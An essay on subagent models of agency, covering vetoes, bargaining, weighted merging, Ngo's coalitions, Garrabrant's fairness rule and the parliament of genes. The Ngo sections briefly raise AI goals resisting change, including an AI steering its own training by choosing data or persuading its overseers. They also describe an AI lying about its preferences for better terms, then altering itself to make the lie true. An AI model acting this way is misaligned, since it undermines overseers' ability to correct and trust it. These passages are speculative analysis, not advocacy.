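Wentworth's committee, whose two members could each veto a change of pizza topping, seemed to show that an agent could avoid exploitation without a single overriding goal. Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members of such a committee have a reason to bargain away their vetoes.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
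|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose half their pizzas arrive with mushroom and an offer to switch to anchovy, and the other half arrive with anchovy and an offer to switch to pepperoni. Their vetoes block every offer, so John gets 1.5 on average and David gets 2. If both promise to allow these changes, their averages rise to 2 and 2.5.

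This deal would not suit David if three-quarters of the pizzas arrived with anchovy, because he would lose his favourite topping so often that his average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. Before the first pizza arrives, David draws lots and gives up his veto with only a one-third probability. On average, they then eat as much anchovy as before, and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell expect that, unless bargaining breaks down, such deals will continue until a single utility function describes the committee's choices.

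They admit that the argument assumes John and David expect the same offers. A reply in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* grants that these vetoes are wasteful, but objects that the argument considers only one way of deciding, in which members compare each offer with what they have now. Showing that this rule is wasteful doesn't show that every agent without a single utility function is wasteful.

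The deal also needs enforcement. When they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers pepperoni, David would gain 1 by breaking the deal and using his veto. Wentworth and Lorell assume a binding contract, or a change to the agent itself, that rules this out. Suppose instead that members can break the deal, but a single breach ends it for good. In the half-and-half case, each member sometimes has to give up 1 now to protect an average gain of 0.5 on every later pizza, so the deal is self-enforcing only if their discount factor is at least 2/3.

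### Parts that disagree about the facts

Critch and Russell drop the assumption that everyone has the same beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimates, so both prefer this bet. No robot with fixed weights would carry it out. The robot always gives Alice everything if her weight is more than two-thirds, always gives Bob everything if her weight is less than one-third, and always splits the cake if her weight is between those values. Even at exactly one-third or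 two-thirds, where the robot is indifferent between two choices, one of the owners does worse than under the bet.

An efficient robot must therefore change its weights as it learns. It multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner assigned to what happened. If the owners start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, while splitting it scores 10.

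Work and Health might make a similar bet about sleep. Suppose Health thinks a short night has an 80 percent chance of causing a mistake at the office the next day, while Work puts the chance at 40 percent. Each mistake after a short night then doubles Health's weight relative to Work's. If they start equal and five short nights in a row lead to mistakes, Health ends up with 32 times the weight of Work. The person will trust Health's forecasts more but also give more weight to what Health wants. Both parts agreed to this because each expected its own forecasts to be better.

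The merged agent can still have a single, though odd, goal. Critch describes the agent as unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and only her wishes matter, and in the other the same is true for Bob. Critch calls this connection between truth and importance a fiction, but suggests that a person who worked this way might feel they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

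Critch also says that a practical agreement, besides being efficient, must leave each side at least as well off as it would be without a deal and give neither side a reason to exaggerate what it wants or how well it could manage alone. The theorem assumes that each side knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. If Health knows something that Work doesn't, the two may want to trade information before they settle on the weights.

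### Ngo's coalitions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks many intelligent agents will remain coalitions. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he considers whether an AI's goals would become more systematic as it grew more intelligent, until it pursued a single simple goal. Based on three assumptions, he suggests that its existing goals might resist this change.

The first is that an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. Ngo grants that this is speculative, since people were still debating whether even whole AI systems understood their situation. He finds the idea more plausible for a broad worldview than for a simple habit, and thinks human inner conflict is hard to describe without it.

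Ngo's second assumption is that the agent also wants to make its goals more systematic, and that any change must be a bargain between this desire and the goals it would alter. One objection is that training could change an AI's goals without such a bargain. Ngo replies that an AI could influence its training, for example by helping to choose the data or persuading the people in charge.

The third assumption is that outside incentives affect how much bargaining power each goal has and how easily the goals can make binding agreements, but don't dominate the agent's behaviour. Ngo says he doesn't know what would make such agreements binding. A later version of an agent may face great pressure to break promises made by an earlier version that was badly mistaken. The earlier version may also not be intelligent enough to predict whether its successor will keep those promises.

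Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Keeping promises to oneself might therefore be a focal point for many agents. This resembles Ainslie's account of personal rules, in which each lapse sets a precedent. Ngo adds that old promises may take up a smaller share of an agent's resources as those resources grow, much as an adult can easily afford a toy they wanted as a child. But a promise to give Family half of all future free time would still take half, however much free time the agent gained.

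### Dividing a cake between linear agents

In 2025 Ngo argued more directly against merging. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and each extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. A merged agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it will value every division of the cake equally, so the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose goal the merged agent will serve, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

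This example depends on every hour being equally valuable. Suppose Work, Health and Family instead value time by the square root of their hours, so that each extra hour is worth less than the one before. A merged agent with equal weights would divide the disputed 42 hours into 14 each. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it would give them 27, 12 and 3 hours. In Critch and Russell's example, half a cake is also worth more than half as much as a whole one, so a robot with roughly equal weights shares the cake. A weighted sum can therefore produce a compromise, although a part with little weight may be dissatisfied with its share.

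In the discussion of Ngo's proposal, one critic added that agents who valued every slice equally should be happy to gamble. Suppose a fixed budget can supply 12 cakes to whichever of Alice and Bob is easier to supply, but only 10 to the other, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. Splitting the budget equally gives each an average of 5.5 cakes. Spending it all on whoever is easier to supply gives each an average of 6, so both should accept that rule in advance.

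Ngo agreed but replied that the deal is fragile. Each side has a reason to mislead the other about its costs during the bargaining. Once one side learns that it will get nothing, it will want to leave. Outsiders can also exploit the rule. For example, a friend of Alice's could sell the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to Alice.

Instead of a weighted sum, Ngo proposes *incentive-compatible* procedures, meaning that each party does best by following them honestly. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, for example, neither has to trust the other. Subagents could also take charge of different kinds of decision, vote between two options or take turns at random. Ngo thinks they should bargain over procedures because nobody can foresee every decision the agent will face. More ambitiously, he suggests that markets could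 combine the subagents' predictions, auctions could decide which of them carries out its plan, and votes could settle which values to pursue. He describes these ideas as tentative and hasn't shown that the system would work as a whole.

### Why the parts might refuse to merge

Another critic argued for merging on the grounds that two agents who can both gain by moving to an efficient arrangement will do so, and will become an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered with the example of a married couple. If the partners make decisions separately without talking, some of their choices will clash. They could avoid this if one of them decided everything and took the other's wishes into account. But a partner who gave up all power would have no way to make the other keep considering those wishes. Ngo thinks people prefer to keep some control for this reason, even though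 they lose something by it, and that democracies similarly accept inefficient competition because it allows citizens to trust their governments.

The partner who gives up control depends on the other's continued goodwill, as Hobbes's subjects depend on their sovereign's. But the couple could merge by building a new agent whose goal includes both their interests from the start, if each could check what they were building.

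A third participant proposed a way to do this, based on an idea from Tim Freeman. Two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a successor to one of them, so that both could see what program it runs. The old AI would then hand over its resources and shut down. Ngo replied that this works if the program's goal is explicit, but not if the program is a neural network nobody can interpret. An AI might also lie about its preferences to get better terms, and then change itself to make the lie true. For example, it might claim to get very angry when it has no cake, and then become an agent that does.

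Ngo's critic thought that the AIs could look for each other's original goals in records of their training, or develop a secure way to reveal their inner workings. Ngo doubted that this would be easy, because a more intelligent agent is also better at deceiving. They were partly disagreeing about future technology, and Ngo's argument would be much weaker if such inspection became reliable.

Ngo accepts that simple goals make merging easier. Companies can combine because nearly all aim to make money for their shareholders. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the interests of two ruling families stood in for those of everyone else. This supports his critic's worry that agents might simplify their goals too quickly to join a powerful coalition. If Family stated its interests as a number of hours per week, it might get those hours and still lose much of what it cared about.

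Another objection is that a coalition doesn't have to be part of the agent's design. A single agent could decide to listen to several others and do whatever their coalition would endorse. Ngo replied that this is like doing economics without companies. A company can be described as a set of contracts between individuals, but that makes it hard to explain a political fight over company policy. This is a good reason to study coalitions, but it doesn't show that they govern better than single agents. A stronger reply is that a single agent could stop listening to the others, but it couldn't ignore a subagent with the power to block its decisions.

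Coalitions can turn into dictatorships too. Ngo admits this but thinks countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. One participant expected dictatorships to stop falling behind once AI could do most human work, because rulers would then no longer depend on their citizens.

### Fairness across possible futures

The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the *independence axiom*, one of the assumptions behind the idea that a rational agent must maximize a single expected utility. The axiom requires that if an agent prefers x to y, it keeps that preference when there is some fixed chance that it will get z instead of either.

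Garrabrant imagines a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would normally choose Boston. But Bob now has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, which he would like much better than either city. They agree to move there if he gets the job and, because that outcome is likely and so good for Bob, to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

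Garrabrant's alternative is to multiply the members' expected utilities instead of adding them. The following numbers produce the couple's choices.

| | California | Boston | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Alice | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Value to Bob | 10 | 4 | 1 |

If California is impossible, Boston scores 1 × 4 = 4 and Atlanta scores 3 × 1 = 3. With an 80 percent chance of California, choosing Boston as the fallback gives Alice 1 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 8.8. Choosing Atlanta gives Alice 1.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. A low expected utility for either person lowers the product, so the rule favours Alice when Bob's prospects are already good. The rule also solves Ngo's problem with the cake. If Alice and Bob share ten equal slices, five each gives a product of 25, while giving all ten to one person gives zero.

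After Bob fails to get the job, a trader could try to exploit the couple by offering to move them from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee, since they would have preferred Boston if California had never been possible. Garrabrant argues that they would refuse because they still follow the plan they made when Bob had a good chance of a better outcome. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that giving up the axiom doesn't make an agent exploitable.

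Critics object that Bob would still be happier in Boston and could pay Alice to move there. Garrabrant assumes that no payment could compensate her, which seems plausible for a choice of where to spend one's life. Another critic points out that an ordinary utility function can produce the same choices if it counts "Atlanta after missing out on California" as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. But the couple would then have to include their idea of fairness in the description of every outcome.

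Garrabrant's rule is consistent with the efficiency theorem. Whether or not California is possible, a weighted sum favours Atlanta over Boston if Alice's utility counts more than 1.5 times as much as Bob's. The couple therefore act as if her weight were below 1.5 times his in the first case and above it in the second. Each choice is efficient by itself, but no fixed weights explain both. The theorem requires one set of weights only within a single plan made in advance, so people with different prospects can make different bargains.

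Garrabrant describes what the couple prefer as a unit, and thinks a person could treat different kinds of preference the same way. But Bob, like Ngo's losing gambler, may try to back out when he learns that he has lost, so someone still has to make him go to Atlanta.

### When every part gains by joining

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when combining into a larger agent would benefit every part. They represent an agent by how likely it is to bring about each outcome, and assume that it values an outcome at the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm comes from language model training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text in its training data. A part gains from joining if it assigns a higher expected value to the combined agent's behaviour than to its own behaviour alone.

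Suppose Work and Family mostly agree that the person should leave the office at six, but differ over the alternatives. We could combine their views by averaging the probabilities they give each option. The *logarithmic pool* instead multiplies the two probabilities for each option, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

| | Work alone | Family alone | Average | Logarithmic pool |
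|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at six | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| Stay late | 8% | 2% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Leave early | 2% | 8% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Expected value to each part | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.417 | −0.360 |

Both parts lose from averaging and gain from the logarithmic pool. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one part without harming another. They compare it to picking a dictator at random, because averaging is equivalent to letting each part control the outcome some of the time.

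The logarithmic pool can benefit everyone only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two, the pooled probability of each outcome always lies between the parts' own probabilities, so at least one part's favourite becomes less likely. For some groups of parts, no choice of weights benefits every part. A part can also gain from joining while one of its own subagents loses. For example, joining might suit Family as a whole but not the subagent of Family that wants to visit the grandparents.

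In Lee and colleagues' model, strengthening one part may also strengthen its opponent. They show that if designers give a benevolent persona more weight while keeping the language model's overall behaviour nearly the same, some opposing persona may also have to gain weight. They don't claim to have identified such personas in a real system.

The results don't favour divided control over merging, because the logarithmic pool itself adds up the parts' utilities with fixed weights. The measure of gain is also unusual, because by Work's own standard, always leaving at six would be better than its present behaviour. Part of the benefit of joining therefore comes from becoming more decisive. The model doesn't cover whether a part would misrepresent its aims to get better terms, or whether it would stay in the group after a bad week.

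### How much trust a merger needs

Suppose Family values a merged agent that keeps its promises at 10, one that stops serving Family at 2, and the present division of control at 7. Family should agree to merge only if it thinks the merged agent has at least a 62.5 percent chance of keeping its promises, since 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 2 = 7. If divided control wasted more and was worth only 4, a 25 percent chance would be enough. Ngo therefore has to show that the danger of betrayal outweighs what the parts lose by keeping their separate powers, not just that trust is difficult.

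Divided control also requires some trust. The figure of 7 assumes that Work respects Family's veto. If Work can get around it, for example by filling every Sunday evening, the veto may protect Family no better than a promise from a merged agent would.

Merging requires the parts to settle the weights in advance and then hand control to something that will apply them. That is realistic for Alice and Bob, who can buy a robot, and perhaps for AIs that can inspect their successor before shutting down. The merged agent will have good reason to keep its goal, as a dictator has good reason to keep the voting rule, so a mistake in the weights could be permanent.

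Work, Health and Family can't transfer control of the person to a robot and shut down. They can agree on a formula that favours going home, but at six on Thursday the person will still be tempted to stay and answer the remaining email.

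## How far the parts of a mind resemble citizens

Applying political models to a mind means treating Work, the pull of that email, as a citizen. This assumes that Work is separate from the other parts, lasts long enough to care about later weeks, and can act on its own behalf. Citizens nearly always meet these conditions, but Work may not. Elster thought a person also differs from a society in having one part in charge.

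In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit describes a common pattern of agents made of other agents, such as states and their citizens or corporations and their departments. Kaj Sotala applies a similar idea to people in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. He models the mind as a collection of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy, and asks how such a collection can behave coherently. For Sotala, coherent people switch to a better strategy for reaching their goals when they become aware of one. People often don't, and under his model this may be because only some of their parts are convinced. Someone may know that staying late is a mistake, for example, and still stay. This description is plausible, but it doesn't show that the parts bargain with one another as citizens do.

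### Kavka's internal prisoner's dilemma

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, argued against the common assumption among philosophers and economists that an individual's choices reflect that person's values and that the hard problems begin when a group has to choose. Musialik and Musialik (2019) explain in *Multiple Utility Concepts* that Kavka started from the fact that people rank their options by several values and seldom find one that is best by all of them. He proposed that a choice sometimes results from a game between subagents, each pursuing one value, rather than from a weighted sum. The person's choice then depends on the rules of the game as well as on the rankings.

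One of his examples was an internal *prisoner's dilemma*, the usual name for the game Work and Family face if they play for only one week. A person in such a game could choose an evening that is bad for both work and family without being mistaken about the facts.

Musialik and Musialik value this account because the subagents need no common scale. In a game, Work and Family each need to know only their own preferences. The economist Amartya Sen had suggested that people also rank their rankings, and the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin had given the person a higher-level decision maker. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected to Thaler and Shefrin that this only moves the single utility function up a level. Musialik and Musialik still think Kavka's payoffs need an explanation, since a theory of choice can't rest on assumed numbers.

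*Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?* (Moreh 1993) questions whether Kavka's dilemmas exist, and *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated* (Kavka 1993) defends them. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* (Gold 2013) examines a related version in which the players are the same person at different times.

Gold compares the parts of a mind to people who can pay into a shared fund. If ten people can each put in £1, and the fund triples before they divide it equally, a contributor gets back only 30p of their own pound. Nobody has a selfish reason to pay in, although all ten would be £2 better off if everyone did. A smoker on different days is in a similar position. The smoker today bears the whole burden of refusing a cigarette, while the smoker on other days gets most of the benefit, so each day the smoker would most like to smoke now and give up tomorrow.

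Gold points out that the comparison is inexact because the days come one after another. Hume's story of two farmers is a closer match. One farmer's corn ripens a day before the other's, and both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a favour. Farmers who met every year could learn to trade favours, but Tuesday's self can't repay or punish Monday's, because Monday's no longer exists. Threats of retaliation therefore work better between lasting parts, such as Work and Family, than between the successive moments of a life.

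Gold's solution is *team reasoning*. The smoker asks what the person over time should do, rather than what would be best for today's self, and then does today's share of it. This requires no ruler or threat, but today's self must see itself as part of a team, and a strong craving may push that thought aside just when the person needs it.

### Where subagents differ from citizens

Subagents can't leave the body they share. This favours agreements that depend on the future, because no part can cheat and then leave town like Korsgaard's thief. It also means the other parts have to live with whatever one part chooses, which Musialik and Musialik consider a natural assumption about a single person. But parts with a stake in each other's success may find it harder to make threats.

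Suppose that Work and Family each add half of the other's payoff in the weekly game to their own. If both keep to their hours, each now gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. If one grabs, it gets 5 and its victim gets 2.5. If both grab, each gets 1.5. Grabbing still pays when the partner keeps the agreement, but the victim now does better to give way than to grab back, so neither would carry out the old threat to grab every week after a breach. The threat that the offender will have to give way from then on does work, and it requires a discount factor of only 0.2. But it would also be an equilibrium for the victim to give way from then on, so the parts need a shared expectation about which of them will give way.

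Citizens are also easier to count than the parts of a mind. Suppose Work turns out to consist of three pulls, toward email, deadlines and promotion, which always agree about the timetable. How counting them as three parts instead of one affects a decision depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | Work as one part | Work as three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Loses if Health and Family agree | Always wins, 3 to 2 |
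| Drawing one ballot | 33% chance of deciding | 60% chance of deciding |
| Unanimous consent | Can block any change | Can block any change |
| A guaranteed six hours for each part | 6 hours | 18 hours |

If each part has one vote, describing Health as several parts gives it more votes, even if nothing else about the person has changed. Copying a part has the same effect, and merging Health with Family leaves them with one vote fewer. Newberry and Ord's moral parliament avoids this problem, because splitting a theory in two also splits its seats. Copying doesn't affect a unanimity rule either, but splitting a part into parts with different aims adds new vetoes. Dividing powers by subject is the least sensitive to how parts are counted, because if Health judges whether the person has slept enough, it doesn't matter whether Health is one part or several.

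One part of a mind may also change what another part wants. Madison's checks depend on officials having motives of their own, but Work could wear down Health's motives until, after a year of short nights, the person no longer minds being tired. Health would then consent to every late evening, without any part breaking a rule. Vetoes and votes don't prevent this, because they reflect only what a part wants now. Ngo assumed that subagents try to preserve themselves, which would give Health a reason to resist early, but he called the assumption speculative. Precommitment protects better against such changes, since a locked savings account stays locked even if its owner's wishes change.

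*The Mind as an Operating System* (2026), a conference paper, considers this kind of takeover worse than inner division. It compares the self to an operating system, which schedules programs and settles conflicts between them without doing their work. In capture, the gravest failure on this account, a pattern learned from parents or built as a defence governs in the person's place while feeling entirely authentic. The paper's example is a successful person who systematically harms others and feels no distress. If this is right, inner peace is poor evidence that a mind is governed well. The account doesn't treat all the parts equally, however, because it counts a decision as the person's own only if an "affective core" can still take part in it.

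But subagents might see one another's workings more clearly than citizens do. That would help every mechanism that depends on noticing a breach, including Myerson's court and the merger of two AIs that can inspect their successor. People often lack this advantage, since they can mistake an evening of email for a rare emergency several times a month. Visibility also helps the strong, as in Cason and Mui's experiments, where bystanders resisted more often when the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. If Work could see which considerations had lately got the person out of the chair, it could prepare an answer to each.

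Many subagents may be too simple to behave like citizens. A craving for sugar doesn't keep accounts or reflect on precedents. Critics of subagent models also object that planning seems to use much of the brain at once, so different goals take turns planning instead of plotting against one another. If Work is the only part able to plan at six on Thursday, Health and Family can't organize resistance as Weingast's farmers and merchants do, and have to rely on what the person arranged earlier.

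A simple part can still impose a penalty without planning to. *Towards sub agent dynamics and conflict* describes preferences as rivals for power inside their host, and gives the example of Bob, torn between concern for animals and politeness to his family. Whichever side loses makes him feel guilty, and he may then give money to an animal charity or make a special effort to be kind to his relatives. Guilt and fatigue have one advantage over a deliberate threat, because no part has to decide whether imposing them is worth the trouble. But they don't depend on whether an agreement was broken, since a person will be just as tired after a late night that every part accepted.

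### The parliament of genes

Genes are a useful comparison because they share a body but don't plan, and biologists can say exactly what each one gains. Most genes have an even chance of reaching each offspring. *Ancient gene drives* explains that such genes increase their own success by making the whole individual more successful. But some genes gain at the others' expense. In certain fruit flies, a gene on a male's X chromosome kills the sperm that carry a Y, so his offspring are mostly daughters, who inherit his X. The gene spreads even though he produces less sperm and, once females outnumber males, would have had more grandchildren through sons.

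In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a "parliament of genes" would suppress selfish genes. It would do so without votes or a speaker. Nearly all the other genes in the body lose from what a selfish gene does, so a mutation that silences it will tend to spread. There are so many other genes that one of them is likely to acquire such a mutation.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, used equations and computer simulations to find out when this works. In their basic model, a selfish gene distorts some trait by an amount *k*. A parent with one selfish and one ordinary copy passes the selfish one to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring instead of half. The distortion also reduces the parent's number of offspring by a share *c*. A rare selfish gene spreads if

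*c* < *t*(1 − *c*),

meaning that it gains more offspring than it loses. A gene that suppresses it costs its carrier a share *s*, and spreads if *s* < *c*.

In one version, *t* = *k*, *c* = *k*/2 and *s* = 0.1. A weak selfish gene with *k* = 0.1 passes to 55 percent of its carrier's offspring and reduces their number by 5 percent. It spreads, and suppressing it would do more harm than good. With *k* = 0.6, the gene passes to 80 percent of offspring and reduces their number by 30 percent. It also spreads, but then the suppressor spreads too, and the selfish gene loses its advantage and disappears. Strong distortions are therefore suppressed, while weak ones survive but do little damage.

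A selfish gene could last indefinitely in this version by keeping *k* below 0.2. But stronger mutants pass themselves on more often and replace the weaker ones, until the distortion is harmful enough for a suppressor to spread. Scott and West conclude that selfish genes evolve toward their own downfall. A subagent that can plan might avoid this by limiting how much it takes. If leaving the desk takes the person ten minutes of arguing with themselves, Work can safely take nine minutes every evening, because resisting would use up more time than it saved.

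Suppressors also take time to appear, so Scott and West modelled a long contest in which new selfish genes and new suppressors keep arising. They divide the genome into a *cabal* of genes that would gain from a certain distortion and a *commonwealth* of all the rest. Write θ for the cabal's share of the genome. If each gene in the cabal is as likely to produce a new distorter as each gene in the commonwealth is to produce a suppressor, the average distortion over time is about

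*k*θ/(1 − θ),

provided the distortion is strong enough for suppression to pay. The table uses *k* = 0.6.

| Cabal's share of the genome | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the Y chromosome in a fruit fly) | 0.0006 |
| 4% (a woman's X chromosomes and the genes outside the cell nucleus) | 0.025 |
| One third | 0.3 |
| One half | 0.6 |

Genome size and the overall mutation rate make no difference, because increasing either one speeds up the production of distorters and suppressors equally. The formula is rough for large cabals, since several selfish genes may be spreading at once. If suppressors were ten times harder to produce than distorters, every figure would be ten times as large, until distorters began to spread at the same time as one another.

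Evidence from fruit flies fits the theory fairly well. In one species, populations with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also have stronger suppression, and suppression has evolved in experiments with two species. When researchers cross different species, the offspring sometimes have badly skewed sex ratios, because the cross separates selfish genes from the genes that had been suppressing their effects. Scott and West don't claim that suppression always succeeds. *Ancient gene drives* discusses selfish genes that have persisted at stable frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years.

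The parliament of genes is the best evidence that order among many parts doesn't require a ruler. Each gene that suppresses selfish genes spreads because it benefits from being in a healthier body, so the arrangement is strictly self-enforcing. Unlike Weingast's farmers, a suppressor gene can work without others acting alongside it.

Work, Health and Family have a harder task than the genes in the commonwealth, which all gain from the individual's success and vastly outnumber any cabal. Health and Family agree that Work should have less time, but not on which of them should get it, and Work makes up a third of the parliament. Selection can also test suppressors in millions of bodies over many generations, whereas a person has one life to find a rule that works.

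The genes' success is also awkward for anyone hoping to do without a ruling goal. Scott and West argue that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximize their own fitness because genes that work against this mostly fail. No gene rules, but the animal still acts much as if it had a single goal.

### Conflict in a brain built for one purpose

In Edge's *Genomic Imprinting*, the biologist David Haig suggests that genes from an animal's mother and genes from its father may favour different actions in different parts of the brain. Haig wonders whether something similar explains indecision in people. A difficult choice can take a whole day, even when either option would be better than continuing to hesitate. Such hesitation might make sense if agents in the mind were having a political argument, but it would make no sense if the mind simply calculated what was best for a single goal.

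Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, show that inner conflict doesn't require genes with different interests. They analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain conflicting "selfish" agents even though the whole system has a single purpose. Conflict can therefore appear inside a group even when natural selection acts only on the group.

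Rivalry between the parts of a mind might serve a single purpose. Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal can either eat or drink, and each action benefits it by as much as it needs the food or water. No part of its brain can track both needs. One part registers only hunger and pulls toward food, another registers only thirst and pulls toward water, and the animal follows the stronger pull. With a hunger of 7 and a thirst of 4, it eats and gains 7, the best it can do, even though neither part registers what is good for the animal as a whole.

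This answers one objection to divided minds, that evolution or a sensible designer would have removed the conflict. It doesn't show that limited minds always work better when their parts compete. The same limits can favour specialists with a coordinator above them, as in many companies. The whole also still has a single purpose, which determines how strongly each part should pull.

The animal also depends on parts that can't exaggerate. If the thirst part always pulled with a strength of 10, the animal would drink, gain 4 instead of 7, and eventually starve. A part fixed by evolution can't learn to exaggerate, but human motives can. Someone who finds that only urgent tasks justify a late evening may begin to feel that every email is urgent, and if their mind follows the strongest pull, they will stay at the desk.
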